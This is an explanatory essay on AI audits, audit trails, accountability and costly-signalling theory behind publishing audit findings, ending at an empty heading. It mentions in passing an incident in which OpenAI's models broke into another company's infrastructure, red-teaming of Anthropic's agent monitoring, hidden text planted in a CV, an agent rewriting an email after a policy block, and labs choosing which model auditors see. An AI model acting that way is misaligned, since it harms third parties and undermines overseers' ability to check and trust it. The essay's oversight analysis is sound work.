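# AI audit trails and the public disclosure of audit findings as signals of accountability

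## What are an AI audit and an audit trail, and what makes a company accountable?

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria. Auditors base their findings on evidence and are independent of the work they check. An audit trail is a traceable record of the steps and decisions in building, testing, releasing and running a system. Auditors use it to learn how the system came to behave as it does. Both ideas are much older than AI, and accountants, airlines and computer-security staff have long relied on them. AI researchers adopted them because companies were publishing principles and safety commitments that outsiders mostly could not check.

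The idea behind both audits and audit trails is accountability, which means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. A company can keep excellent records, pass an audit and publish the result without being accountable in this sense.

### From principles to audits

Many organisations published statements of AI principles in the late 2010s. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) cites more than 80 that had done so, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. The report grew out of an April 2019 workshop and had 59 authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. It criticises the principles as non-binding, and says that it is often unclear what actions follow from them and that outsiders are badly placed to tell whether a developer keeps to them. It notes that air passengers trust an aircraft maker because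 of the technologies, laws and institutions that surround flying, not because of the company's publicity about safety.

Their remedy was for developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that can be checked against evidence. The two most relevant of the report's ten recommendations were a task force on how to conduct and pay for third-party audits of AI systems, and audit-trail requirements, written by standards bodies, for safety-critical uses of AI. They admitted that nobody had yet settled how to audit an AI system. They also left open whether the auditor should be a body with government-backed power to impose sanctions, agencies within a government, private experts, or a company's own auditors with some of the results disclosed. They warned that some important claims cannot be verified.

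*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), a shorter version published in *Science*, connects the two proposals. Developers have to document their work before anyone can audit it, and an auditor who sees confidential material can vouch for a company's claim without the company having to publish that material.

Outsiders began to scrutinise internal practice at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, only in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first case to March, when one staff member of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which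 OpenAI's models had broken into another company's infrastructure. Both were embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company with access to its systems, staff and documents. They were small and narrow, and the chief executives of both companies have since promised to host more.

### The parts of an audit

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and says the software treats men and women equally. Nobody can audit that claim until "equally" is defined. It might mean that the software recommends the same share of men and women, that equally qualified men and women have the same chance of being recommended, or that the software makes mistakes equally often for both groups. Software can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others.

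An auditor therefore needs a criterion, a statement specific enough for evidence to show whether the company meets it. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018), an international standard that auditors in many industries use, allows criteria to come from laws, contracts or an organisation's own policies. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) gives the four-fifths rule as an example of a precise criterion for hiring tools. Under that rule, from US employment practice, each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate.

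If the software puts forward 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the rates are 30% and 21%, and the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.70, below the 0.80 threshold. The auditor's finding is that the software does not meet the criterion, and the counts are the evidence. With 250 women put forward, the ratio would be 0.83 and the software would pass, but only on that criterion. It could still be treating men and women unequally if the women in the pool were better qualified, so a company that advertised the result as proof of fairness would be claiming more than the auditor had found.

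Findings also depend on how much the auditor examined. ISO notes that auditors have limited time and generally work from samples, so the choice of sample affects how much confidence a conclusion deserves. The May 2026 edition of ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* mainly adds guidance on remote auditing.

Under these definitions, an "independent" auditor can be an employee of the company being audited. The European Union's railway agency (ERA) reproduces the general ISO definition in its glossary, and under the *Audit* entry, auditors can show independence by having no responsibility for the activity they audit. A compliance officer at the hiring company who had no part in building the software could therefore audit it, and the company could base its own declaration of conformity on the result.

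An auditor who wants to know why the ratio is 0.70 needs the audit trail. The team may have seen the gap in testing and released the software anyway, or the gap may have opened after an update that nobody tested. The selection rates would look the same in both cases, even though the company had behaved differently. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *audit trail* as a chronological record from which someone can reconstruct a sequence of events. Brundage and colleagues would extend the record back from a system's operation to its design and testing, and even to the first decision about its purpose. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) separate records *from* a system, such as logs of each applicant's score, from records *about* it, such as the risk assessment that managers signed before release. An auditor would need some of each to decide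 between the two explanations of the gap.

### Evaluations, red teams, certificates and system cards

People often call any outside look at an AI system an "audit". Several other activities overlap with auditing and provide evidence for it, but they support different conclusions.

A model evaluation measures what a model does. For example, an evaluator might report that the hiring software puts forward 30% of men and 21% of women. That measurement becomes part of an audit only when someone judges it against a criterion. Most outside work on frontier models has been evaluation. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators typically test a version of the model through an external interface, so they see little of how the developer monitors and uses the model internally. A recent example of pre-release testing is METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released in June 2026.

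In a red-team exercise, people try to make a system fail, often by thinking like an attacker. A red team might add hidden text to a CV to see whether the hiring software ranks it higher. A successful attempt proves that the system has a weakness, but a failed one proves little because a better attacker may have succeeded. Neither result establishes that the company meets a standard. The March 2026 red-team exercise at Anthropic revealed several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about, which is valuable, but it did not determine whether Anthropic keeps its commitments.

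Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. It commonly follows an audit, and ISO lists the certification audit as one type of third-party audit. In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies assess certain high-risk AI systems before they go on the market (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). A buyer who sees only the certificate learns that the system passed, but not how narrowly or on what evidence.

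A system card is a developer's own report on a model, usually with test results and a description of safeguards. It may be candid and detailed and include tests by outsiders, but the company chooses what goes into it. The hiring company could publish the 0.83 and leave out the breakdown by age. An outsider can review such a document, as METR did in May 2026 with one section of Anthropic's February risk report. Such a review is closer to an audit if the reviewer judges the claims against stated criteria and has access to the evidence behind them.

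### Who does the audit

The auditor's relationship to the company largely determines what the auditor can see and who decides what the public learns.

Employees who do an internal audit usually have the best access. At the hiring company, they could read the code, query the training data and talk to the engineers, unless colleagues blocked them. But they work for the organisation they are judging, and *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) describes their independence as compromised. It suggests making them answer to the board instead of management. Management normally decides what happens to their report, and Verma and colleagues note that the results rarely reach anyone outside the company.

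When a company commissions an audit from another organisation, the contract sets the auditor's access and often the terms of publication. The auditor may see almost as much as an employee would, or only a prepared extract. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) discusses the case of HireVue, which makes software for assessing job candidates and had the consultancy ORCAA audit its product. The findings reached the public through HireVue, and the paper takes the conflicted reporting that followed as evidence that a client can manipulate even a hired consultant's work.

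Journalists, academics and campaigners can also audit a system without the company's cooperation. If they can get access to the hiring software, for example, they might send it pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. An advantage of such tests, which Cen and Alur (2024) emphasise in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, is that the tester can attribute the output to the system itself. But testers cannot learn from queries alone what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Outside auditors can publish what they like, but they risk retaliation from the company and attacks on their methods, as Birhane and colleagues observe.

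Outside auditors nonetheless have an impressive record. The news organisation ProPublica, which the maker had not commissioned, found racial bias in COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. According to Raji and colleagues, the US standards agency regularly tested face-recognition software for years but began measuring differences between demographic groups only after an outside audit called Gender Shades. The agency then found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

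Not everyone would call such work an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) limits the term, for its own purposes, to outside examinations with formal access and a definite outcome such as pass or fail. Birhane and colleagues require only an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. Their broader definition fits the history better, since some of the most consequential findings came from people no company had given access. The requirement of formal access is still a reminder that a study without it leaves much of a company's conduct unexamined.

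The labels for auditors can also mislead readers of an audit report, because researchers define them differently. Cen and Alur call an auditor "external" if the company hired it and "third-party" if the company did not. Birhane and colleagues call the same hired auditor "internal" because it has a contract with the company. For Raji and colleagues, a "third-party" auditor can be one the company has engaged. When a company announces a third-party audit, readers therefore still don't know who chose the auditor, who paid, or who could withhold the report.

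### What accountability requires

Writers on AI mostly borrow their definition of accountability from public administration. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the hiring company, the forum might be an employment regulator, a court, or an employer that bought the software.

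Scholars have disagreed about whether the last element is necessary, and some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who think that sanctions must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", though, because an ombudsman without formal powers may still win redress for people, and bad publicity can end a career. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds the standards against which the forum judges, and treats accountability as absent if any element is missing.

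The trail, the audit and the publication each fall short of this definition. The trail gives the hiring company the means to explain itself, but nobody may ever read it. An audit adds questions and a judgement, but auditors seldom have the power to punish. Bovens makes this point about public audit offices, which can expose waste but usually have to leave enforcement to parliament. If the hiring company's auditor reports only to the managers who released the software, those managers can ignore the 0.70 figure.

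Publishing an audit finding puts it in front of regulators, customers and job applicants, whom the company did not choose as its judges, but does not oblige any of them to act. For this reason, Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability rather than a form of it, and *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, treats disclosure as valuable mainly for its contribution to accountability. Publicity can itself be a consequence for the company if employers stop buying its software, but it is a weaker one when the people harmed can't choose the software, as job applicants rarely can. Avin and colleagues argue that audits build trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences.

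Voluntary audits, which are most of what frontier developers have agreed to so far, fit this scheme imperfectly. Bovens accepts that an actor may impose the obligation on itself, and gives the voluntary audit as his example, but he also requires that the actor not be free to give any account it likes. A company that hires an auditor and keeps the right to withhold the report meets the first condition but barely meets the second. It comes closer to meeting both if it gives up that right before it knows what the auditor will find.

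## Why would publishing an audit make a company more believable?

An honest company and a dishonest one can describe their safety practices in the same words, so outsiders who cannot look inside have little reason to believe either. Economists have studied how the honest one can make itself believed, and their answer explains why it matters so much whether a company gives up control over an audit report before it knows the result.

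### Costly signals

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) sets out the basic model with an example about hiring. Applicants know how productive they are, but employers cannot see it. In the simplest version, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Education makes nobody more productive in this model, but each unit of it takes half a unit of money and effort for the more productive applicants and a full unit for the others.

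Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A productive applicant who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than the 1 they would get without studying. A less productive applicant who studies ends up with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they are better off not studying. Only the productive applicants study, so employers are right to pay educated applicants more. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect. If employers ask for less than 1 unit, everyone studies, and if they ask for more than 2, nobody does.

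A costly signal is a statement or act that is believable because it would cost an insincere sender more than a sincere one. If education cost more able and less able workers the same, for example, employers would learn nothing from it, however expensive it was. A statement of AI principles is usually not a costly signal, because a careless company can publish one as easily as a careful company.

Political scientists adopted the idea to explain how governments make threats and promises believable. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of cost, based on whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and whether the amount depends on what the sender does afterwards. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the same four kinds to AI. Auditing offers an example of each.

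| Kind of cost | When the company pays | What happens if it keeps its word | Example from auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | It pays all the same | Building a system to record decisions |
| Installment costs | Later | It pays all the same | Storing and maintaining the records for years |
| Tying hands | Later | It avoids the cost | Announcing in advance that it will publish the findings |
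| Reducible costs | Now | It recovers some or all of the cost | Lodging a deposit that it gets back on publication |

CSET's examples are broader and include investment in testing facilities (sunk), tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres (installment), public commitments to test models (tying hands) and investment in more interpretable models (reducible). CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down. That definition fits tying hands well, but a sender can't recover a sunk cost whether or not it backs down. Sunk costs can still be informative if only a sincere sender would think the expense worthwhile.

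### What each step of an audit signals

Quek points out that most real acts combine several kinds of cost. Keeping an audit trail is one example. The company that sells hiring software pays a sunk cost to build the logging system and installment costs to run it. An honest company and a dishonest one pay about the same for both, so the spending alone does little to show which is which. But the records may later incriminate the dishonest company. If its managers saw that women's selection rate was only 0.70 of men's and released the software anyway, the trail preserves the proof. That risk deters them only if they expect someone outside the company to read the records.

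Quek notes that a sender can sometimes stop paying installment costs. The hiring company could announce that it will keep records for five years, then delete them after one, so the announcement needs to be backed by something that ties the company's hands, such as a contract. A trail also resembles a reducible cost in that it makes a later audit cheaper, but a company that never lets an auditor in forfeits the saving.

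Giving an auditor access takes staff time and creates some risk of leaks, but these burdens are similar for every company. An insincere company also risks the auditor finding a safety problem. How much that risk matters depends on what the auditor may do with the finding. If the report goes only to management, even an unsafe company can open its systems with little to fear.

Promising in advance to publish an audit is the clearest case of tying hands. Making the promise does the company no immediate harm, but if the audit goes badly, the company must either publish a damaging report or publicly break its word. An unsafe company is more likely to face that choice, so it has more reason not to make the promise.

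Publishing a report after reading it is a much weaker signal. A company with a clean report loses little by releasing it, whether the company is safe or was merely lucky. Readers may still have good reason to believe the report, because an independent auditor wrote it and the company could not easily have faked it. But they are then relying on the auditor's evidence, and they need to know how the company chose what to publish. A company that publishes an unfavourable report does lose something by it, so readers can reasonably give it credit for candour, though not for safety.

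Quek tested how people respond to the four kinds of cost in an experiment with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants imagined that one country had threatened another with war over a disputed territory, and judged whether it would carry out the threat. The threat came with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. When the cost was sunk, paid in installments or due only if the country backed down, a cost of 10 made the threat more credible than a cost of 0, but a cost of 2 did not. Reducible costs raised credibility even at 2.

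Threats of war between unnamed countries are a long way from corporate audits, so I would not read the exact pattern across. 

The result suggests that a token audit may not make a company any more believable, and that a refundable deposit might make it somewhat more believable at little cost. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss a similar device for governments, which would place assets in escrow and forfeit them if they broke a commitment. They regard reducible costs as among the more promising signals but note that such schemes have little precedent.

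### Why silence should count as bad news

If only companies with good results publish, readers can learn something from a company's decision not to. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, used this idea to argue that almost everyone will disclose voluntarily.

Suppose auditors give companies scores from 1 to 5, and each score is equally common. A company can publish its score or stay silent, but cannot lie about it. If every company stayed silent, readers would assume the average, 3, so companies with a 4 or 5 would benefit from publishing. Once they do, readers know that the silent companies scored 1, 2 or 3 and assume a 2, so the companies with a 3 publish as well. The average among those left is 1.5, which gives the companies with a 2 a reason to publish. Only those with a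 1 remain silent, and readers can work out their score.

If readers treated every unpublished audit as a failed one, nobody would need to make companies publish. Economists call this process unravelling. It depends on publication being free, on readers knowing that the company has a result, and on readers assuming that a withheld result is bad.

Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) drops the assumption that publishing does a company no harm. An audit report may help competitors, attackers or people suing the company. Suppose this harm is equivalent to losing slightly more than one point of reputation. Companies with a 4 or 5 still publish, but those with a 3 stay silent because publishing would gain them only one point over the 2 that readers assume for silent companies. The silent group now includes some respectable companies, so readers would be wrong to assume the worst about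 every company in it.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) considers an audience that doesn't know whether the company has anything to disclose. A company that hides a bad audit can then look like one that was never audited. This is a serious problem for voluntary audits of AI, because a company can commission one without telling anybody.

Even when the other conditions hold, people may not be suspicious enough of those who withhold information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold what they knew and receivers had to respond. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were too trusting of senders who withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their judgements. Senders' predictions of receivers' reactions were accurate on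 average, and senders used those predictions to decide how much to withhold.

Feedback is a problem for audits because a customer who gives a silent company the benefit of the doubt may never find out what the unpublished report said, and so has little chance to learn from the mistake. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

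### A worked example

To compare these effects, imagine 1,000 companies, 500 safe and 500 unsafe. An audit comes out clean for 90% of the safe companies and 30% of the unsafe ones. Before any audit, a reader should give each company a 50% chance of being safe. Afterwards, the reader can apply Bayes' rule by counting how many safe and unsafe companies would have produced what the reader sees.

| What the reader sees | Safe companies | Unsafe companies | Chance that the company is safe |
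|---|---|---|---|
| A clean report from the only audit, which the company had to publish | 450 | 150 | 75% |
| A clean report, the best of three independent audits | about 500 | about 329 | about 60% |
| Three clean reports from three audits, all of which the company had to publish | about 365 | about 14 | about 96% |
| Silence after an audit that everyone knows about | 50 | 350 | 12.5% |
| Silence, when half of companies commission an audit and nobody knows which | 275 | 425 | about 39% |

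After a single clean report, a reader's confidence that the company is safe rises from 50% to 75%. If the company may hire three auditors and publish only the best result, an unsafe company fails to get a clean report only when all three auditors catch it. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so about 66% of unsafe companies have a clean report to publish. Nearly all safe companies do too, so a clean report now raises confidence only to about 60%. A reader who doesn't know about the other two audits will still be 75% confident.

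If the company had to publish all three of those audits, three clean reports would raise belief to about 96%, provided that the auditors were independent and did not share a blind spot. The audits lose most of their value as evidence when the company can choose which results to publish.

A company can select for a favorable audit result without hiring extra auditors. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, mentions that a lab could deceptively choose which model to show outside auditors. A company could also test several versions privately and submit the one that passed, or stop an audit that was going badly and begin another.

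The last two rows of the table cover companies that stay silent. If everyone knows that an audit took place and that companies always publish clean results, a silent company must have had a bad one, and belief in its safety falls to 12.5%. If only half of companies commission audits, and safe and unsafe companies are equally likely to do so, most silent companies had no audit, and belief falls only to about 39%. The uncertainty Dye describes therefore means that a company hiding a bad report loses about 11 points of belief instead of 37.5.

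### Giving up control in advance

The example also shows why the timing of a promise to publish matters. Suppose a company is deciding whether to announce that it has commissioned an audit and will publish the findings by a certain date. If the audit is clean, the company publishes it either way, and readers' belief is 75%. If the audit is bad, a company that made no announcement can stay silent and keep belief at 39%, while belief in a company that made the announcement falls to 12.5%. The promise therefore lowers belief by about 27 points when the audit is bad.

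That happens to 10% of safe companies and 70% of unsafe ones. On average, a safe company loses less than 3 points by making the promise, and an unsafe company loses about 19. This is the difference in cost that Spence's model requires, and it exists even though both companies make the same promise and pay the auditor the same fee. The calculation leaves out what readers would infer from the promise itself. If they understood the difference, they would think better of a company as soon as it made the promise and worse of one that refused.

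If a company promises to publish an audit after seeing the result, the promise adds no evidence of safety beyond the report itself. Any company with a clean report can make that promise without risk, including the 30% of unsafe companies that passed.

An early promise to publish an audit makes a company more believable only if the company has some idea of whether it is safe and readers would notice if the report failed to appear. A company that is sincerely mistaken about its safety will promise as readily as one that is right, though its audit report is still good evidence. Announcing the audit publicly helps because the company can't then claim that there was no audit, and a deadline prevents it from claiming that the report is merely late.

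A company can go further and give up control over whether an audit is published, for instance by giving the auditor the right to publish it. Patell and Guest call the equivalent step between governments a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes a commitment difficult or impossible to break later. Readers then need to trust the auditor and the terms of the contract, but they no longer have to guess whether the company would break its promise to publish if the findings were bad.

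### Can a rich company afford any signal?

Spending on an audit cannot by itself show that a leading AI developer takes safety seriously, because these companies have a great deal of money. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. A well-funded company with little concern for safety could also have paid for a document of that length. Withholding the model from general sale was more informative, because a company indifferent to misuse would have had less reason to give up the revenue, although companies can also restrict a launch for commercial reasons.

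Patell and Guest give a reason to think that even heavy spending can fail to reassure others. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government would gain more from calming its rivals than a restrained one would, because it could exploit them later, so it would be willing to pay any sunk or installment cost that a restrained one would. An unsafe AI company could be in a similar position if public trust kept away inspectors who would otherwise discover its problems.

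Tying hands avoids this difficulty because the company is penalized only if it breaks its word. The penalty still has to exceed what the company would gain by breaking it, and Patell and Guest doubt that reputational penalties could be large enough for a government on the verge of overwhelming power. Most companies are more vulnerable to reputational damage because they still need customers, staff and the tolerance of regulators. But a developer that expected to dominate its industry might accept temporary bad publicity, so its promise to publish is less reassuring unless a court or a contract can enforce it.

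The objection about money applies less to the audit report itself. If an auditor passes only 30% of unsafe companies, whether rich or poor, a clean result is equally strong evidence of safety for both. Money would matter if it made the auditor more lenient. If 60% of unsafe companies passed, a clean report would raise confidence that a company is safe to only 60%, even if publication were compulsory.

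Intentions can also change after a sincere signal, which Patell and Guest call "type shift". One of CSET's examples of installment costs is Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its chatbot Claude until another company had launched a similar product. CSET took this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the corner-cutting that followed the release of ChatGPT. The costly delay did not oblige Anthropic to hold back again, and it later released models that it presented as frontier models. A clean audit doesn't bind a company's future conduct either, so a company that wants people to keep believing it has to commit to later audits as well.

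### Unintended and misread signals

Companies also send signals unintentionally. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats companies' visible outputs as signals that influence social and economic behaviour around AI, alongside demands for transparency from governments and campaigners. Readers interpret an audit in light of everything else they see the company do.

Researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks received OpenAI's system card for the model well, and CSET considered it as a possible signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. It was less successful as a signal because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier did more to shape OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous research preview, but its popularity led competitors to speed up or bypass their own safety and ethics reviews.

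Audiences also respond differently to the same signal. In a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that both sunk costs and tying hands made a country seem more resolved, but how much more depended on the politicians' existing views on foreign policy. In an earlier game-based experiment by Quek, players with more resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, as the theory predicts, but opponents were no more likely to give way to players who paid it. An audit might likewise distinguish safe companies from unsafe ones without changing the minds of people who already distrust or admire the company.

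People can also believe a signal too readily. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, found that people were more likely to trust someone whose promise had taken more effort to send, although those senders were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, the recipients did not believe that promises that took more effort were more reliable. People might similarly trust a company more because its audit report is long and took a lot of work, regardless of what the report contains.

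A specific finding makes such mistakes less likely than a general display of effort does. Readers who know the criterion, the result and the number of audits can judge the evidence for themselves. Silence is harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether a company is protecting its security or hiding a failure. A company that announces an audit beforehand and has the auditor vouch for its claims can keep sensitive details private without leaving the public to guess whether it passed.

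## What must a company record so that an auditor can follow its decisions?

An auditor needs a dated test result and an approval that names the approver to find out whether anyone at the hiring company knew before the release that women were selected at only 0.70 times the rate of men.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording human decisions in the same log as technical events. According to the paper, ordinary engineering tools track code, data and test scores closely but often omit who approved a change, on what conditions and why. The log would record decisions as three types of entry. An approval permits something, such as using a dataset or releasing a model. A waiver permits an exception to a normal control, for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is someone's statement that a fact is true, for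 example that the company holds the licences for its data. Each entry names the decision's owner and gives the reasons, the exact versions it covers, any conditions and the supporting documents.

### The record at each stage

The table applies this scheme to the hiring company. The signatories are examples, since companies divide the work differently, but every decision needs a named owner.

| Stage | What the company records | Who signs | What an auditor can find out |
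|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended and excluded uses, known risks, any model bought from another developer | The executive who will own the product | Do customers use the software for something nobody approved? |
| Data | The source of each dataset, permission to use it, what the filters removed | The head of data, with a lawyer attesting to the licences | Did the company have the right to use these CVs, and whose did it leave out? |
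| Training | Versions of code and data, settings, a fingerprint of the finished model (a short code computed from it) | The engineering lead | Which data and code produced this model? |
| Testing | Every test, the version tested, the results, known gaps | The head of testing | When did the company learn of the 0.70 ratio? |
| Release | The decision, the evidence and objections, conditions and waivers | The executive or committee with power to release | Who accepted the risk, and why? |
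| Operation | The live version, changes to its configuration, who can make them, monitoring results | The operations manager | Is the version in use the one that the company tested? |
| Incidents | When someone noticed, who investigated, what they did about it | The incident lead, and a senior manager who closes the case | Did the company fix the cause, and how quickly? |

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) pairs such records with tests that an auditor could run on them. The auditor could search a developer's decisions for releases that its safety framework (its published rules for severe risks) stopped or changed. If there were none over several years, the framework might not be influencing decisions. Board minutes would show whether a release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. The auditor could also trace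 a worrying output to its source in the training data and check why the filters let that data through. Comparing the fingerprints of the tested model and the model on sale would show whether they were the same model.

Staff can change a system's behaviour without touching the model, by editing its standing instructions, the documents it searches or the filters on its output. Ojewale and colleagues would therefore give each of these a version number, as well as the model. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a tool for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, has a separate category for logs that do not identify the system's version. An auditor might be able to use such a log to confirm that the software rejected an applicant, but not to identify which version made the decision.

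The trail may also have to span more than one company. If the hiring company built its product on another developer's model, that developer may refuse to share its raw logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the developer instead publish a signed reference to the relevant entry, with a few harmless details such as the version number. An auditor could then connect the two trails without seeing the developer's secrets.

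### Two release decisions

Suppose a company sells hiring software that turns out to rank women lower, and an auditor searches the company's log for entries on version 3. A test on 3 March found a ratio of 0.70, and two days later the head of testing objected to releasing the software. On 9 March the product director signed a waiver allowing ten customers to try it for 60 days while engineers worked on the problem. On 20 April someone changed a setting that made version 3 available to every customer, and the log contains no approval for that change. The auditor can conclude that the director knowingly authorised the trial and that nobody authorised the wider release.

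The second company has a presentation with the line "fairness testing complete" and an engineer's spreadsheet of results with no version number. The director approved the release in a chat that the company has since deleted. The auditor can't tell whether the tests covered the version on sale or whether the director saw the results. This company may have been more careful than the first, but it can't prove it.

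Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar problem at an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators could use a good trail to find out which version of the chatbot was running, how staff had configured it and who had approved it. They would still have to interview people and analyse the system to learn why it gave that advice, because a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes.

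### When AI agents do the work

Companies increasingly give work to AI agents, which can edit code, query databases and send emails on their own. An audit trail that covers only human staff therefore misses much of what these companies do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, the tools it uses and the parameters it gives them, the results, and its reasoning, including plans it rejected.

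A list of completed actions is not enough for an auditor, as an example in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows. An agent looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions, but not that a policy check blocked the agent's first draft, or that the agent rewrote the email and a person approved the second version. Without those entries, an auditor can't distinguish a routine email from an attempt to get around the policy. The paper also shows formally that leaving one necessary field out of a log can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For example, an auditor can't check a rule that requires human approval if the log has no field for approvals.

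It also matters which system records an approval. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make this checkable, the firm adopts a precise policy that every external email with an attachment must have a permission that a person approved in advance and a separate server issued. The agent's chat window records that a user clicked to confirm one such email, but the server's complete log contains no permission for it, which is enough to contradict the claim. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour. Zhao would have the auditor call that case undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failing. Otherwise, a company could avoid adverse findings by keeping poor records.

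### How a hash chain exposes changes

A company that keeps its own records can edit them. Engineers make edits detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so every fingerprint depends on all the entries before it.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but simple arithmetic can show the principle. A simplified version represents each entry by a number, adds the previous entry's fingerprint, multiplies the sum by 47 and keeps the last three digits as the new fingerprint. The first entry has no predecessor, so its calculation starts from 0. In this example, someone at the company later changes the test result in the first entry from 0.70 to 0.83.

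| Entry | Fingerprint in the original log | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test finds a ratio of 0.70 (70), later changed to 0.83 (83) | (0 + 70) × 47 = 3,290, so 290 | (0 + 83) × 47 = 3,901, so 901 |
| 2. Manager number 12 approves the release (12) | (290 + 12) × 47 = 14,194, so 194 | (901 + 12) × 47 = 42,911, so 911 |
| 3. Version 3 goes live (3) | (194 + 3) × 47 = 9,259, so 259 | (911 + 3) × 47 = 42,958, so 958 |

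If the forger changes only the text, an auditor who recomputes the first fingerprint gets 901 instead of the logged 290. If the forger also corrects that fingerprint, the second one should now be 911, but the log still has 194. This toy function has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so a forger could easily find a false entry that produced the right one. SHA-256 has 2<sup>256</sup> possible fingerprints and is designed to make such a search infeasible.

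The forger can instead recompute the whole chain, which produces a consistent log ending in 958. Only someone who already holds the original final fingerprint, 259, can detect the forgery. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, acknowledges that a rewrite of the entire log is detectable only against a copy of the fingerprint kept elsewhere. The company therefore needs to deposit its latest fingerprint with an outsider, such as its auditor or a public timestamping service. It should do so often, because it can still rewrite anything added since the last deposit.

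A company can give an outsider a fingerprint of a record today and keep the record itself private. When the company reveals the record years later, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches. Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that a commitment has to be "hiding", so that the fingerprint reveals nothing about the record, and "binding", so that the company can't later produce a different record with the same fingerprint.

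An ordinary fingerprint may not keep an entry secret. Someone who knows that the entry contains a ratio between 0.00 and 1.00 can compute the fingerprints of all 101 possibilities and find the match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the entry and keeping that number secret until it reveals the record. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a method for proving how a developer trained a language model, adds randomness to its commitments for the same reason.

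More elaborate schemes let an auditor check facts about records that stay secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer makes cryptographic commitments to its training data and model, and proves that training on the data produced the model. Auditors can later get answers to questions about the data or the model without seeing either. According to the survey, proving facts about training is far harder than proving that a model produced a particular output. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes keeping a running transcript of commitments to each training step, which verifiers could later check against the data and the finished model.

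Commitments would help limit the selective publication that weakens voluntary audits. If a company lodged a commitment to each audit report on receiving it, the company could not later replace a bad report with a better one. It could still withhold the report unless a contract or law required disclosure.

### False and missing entries

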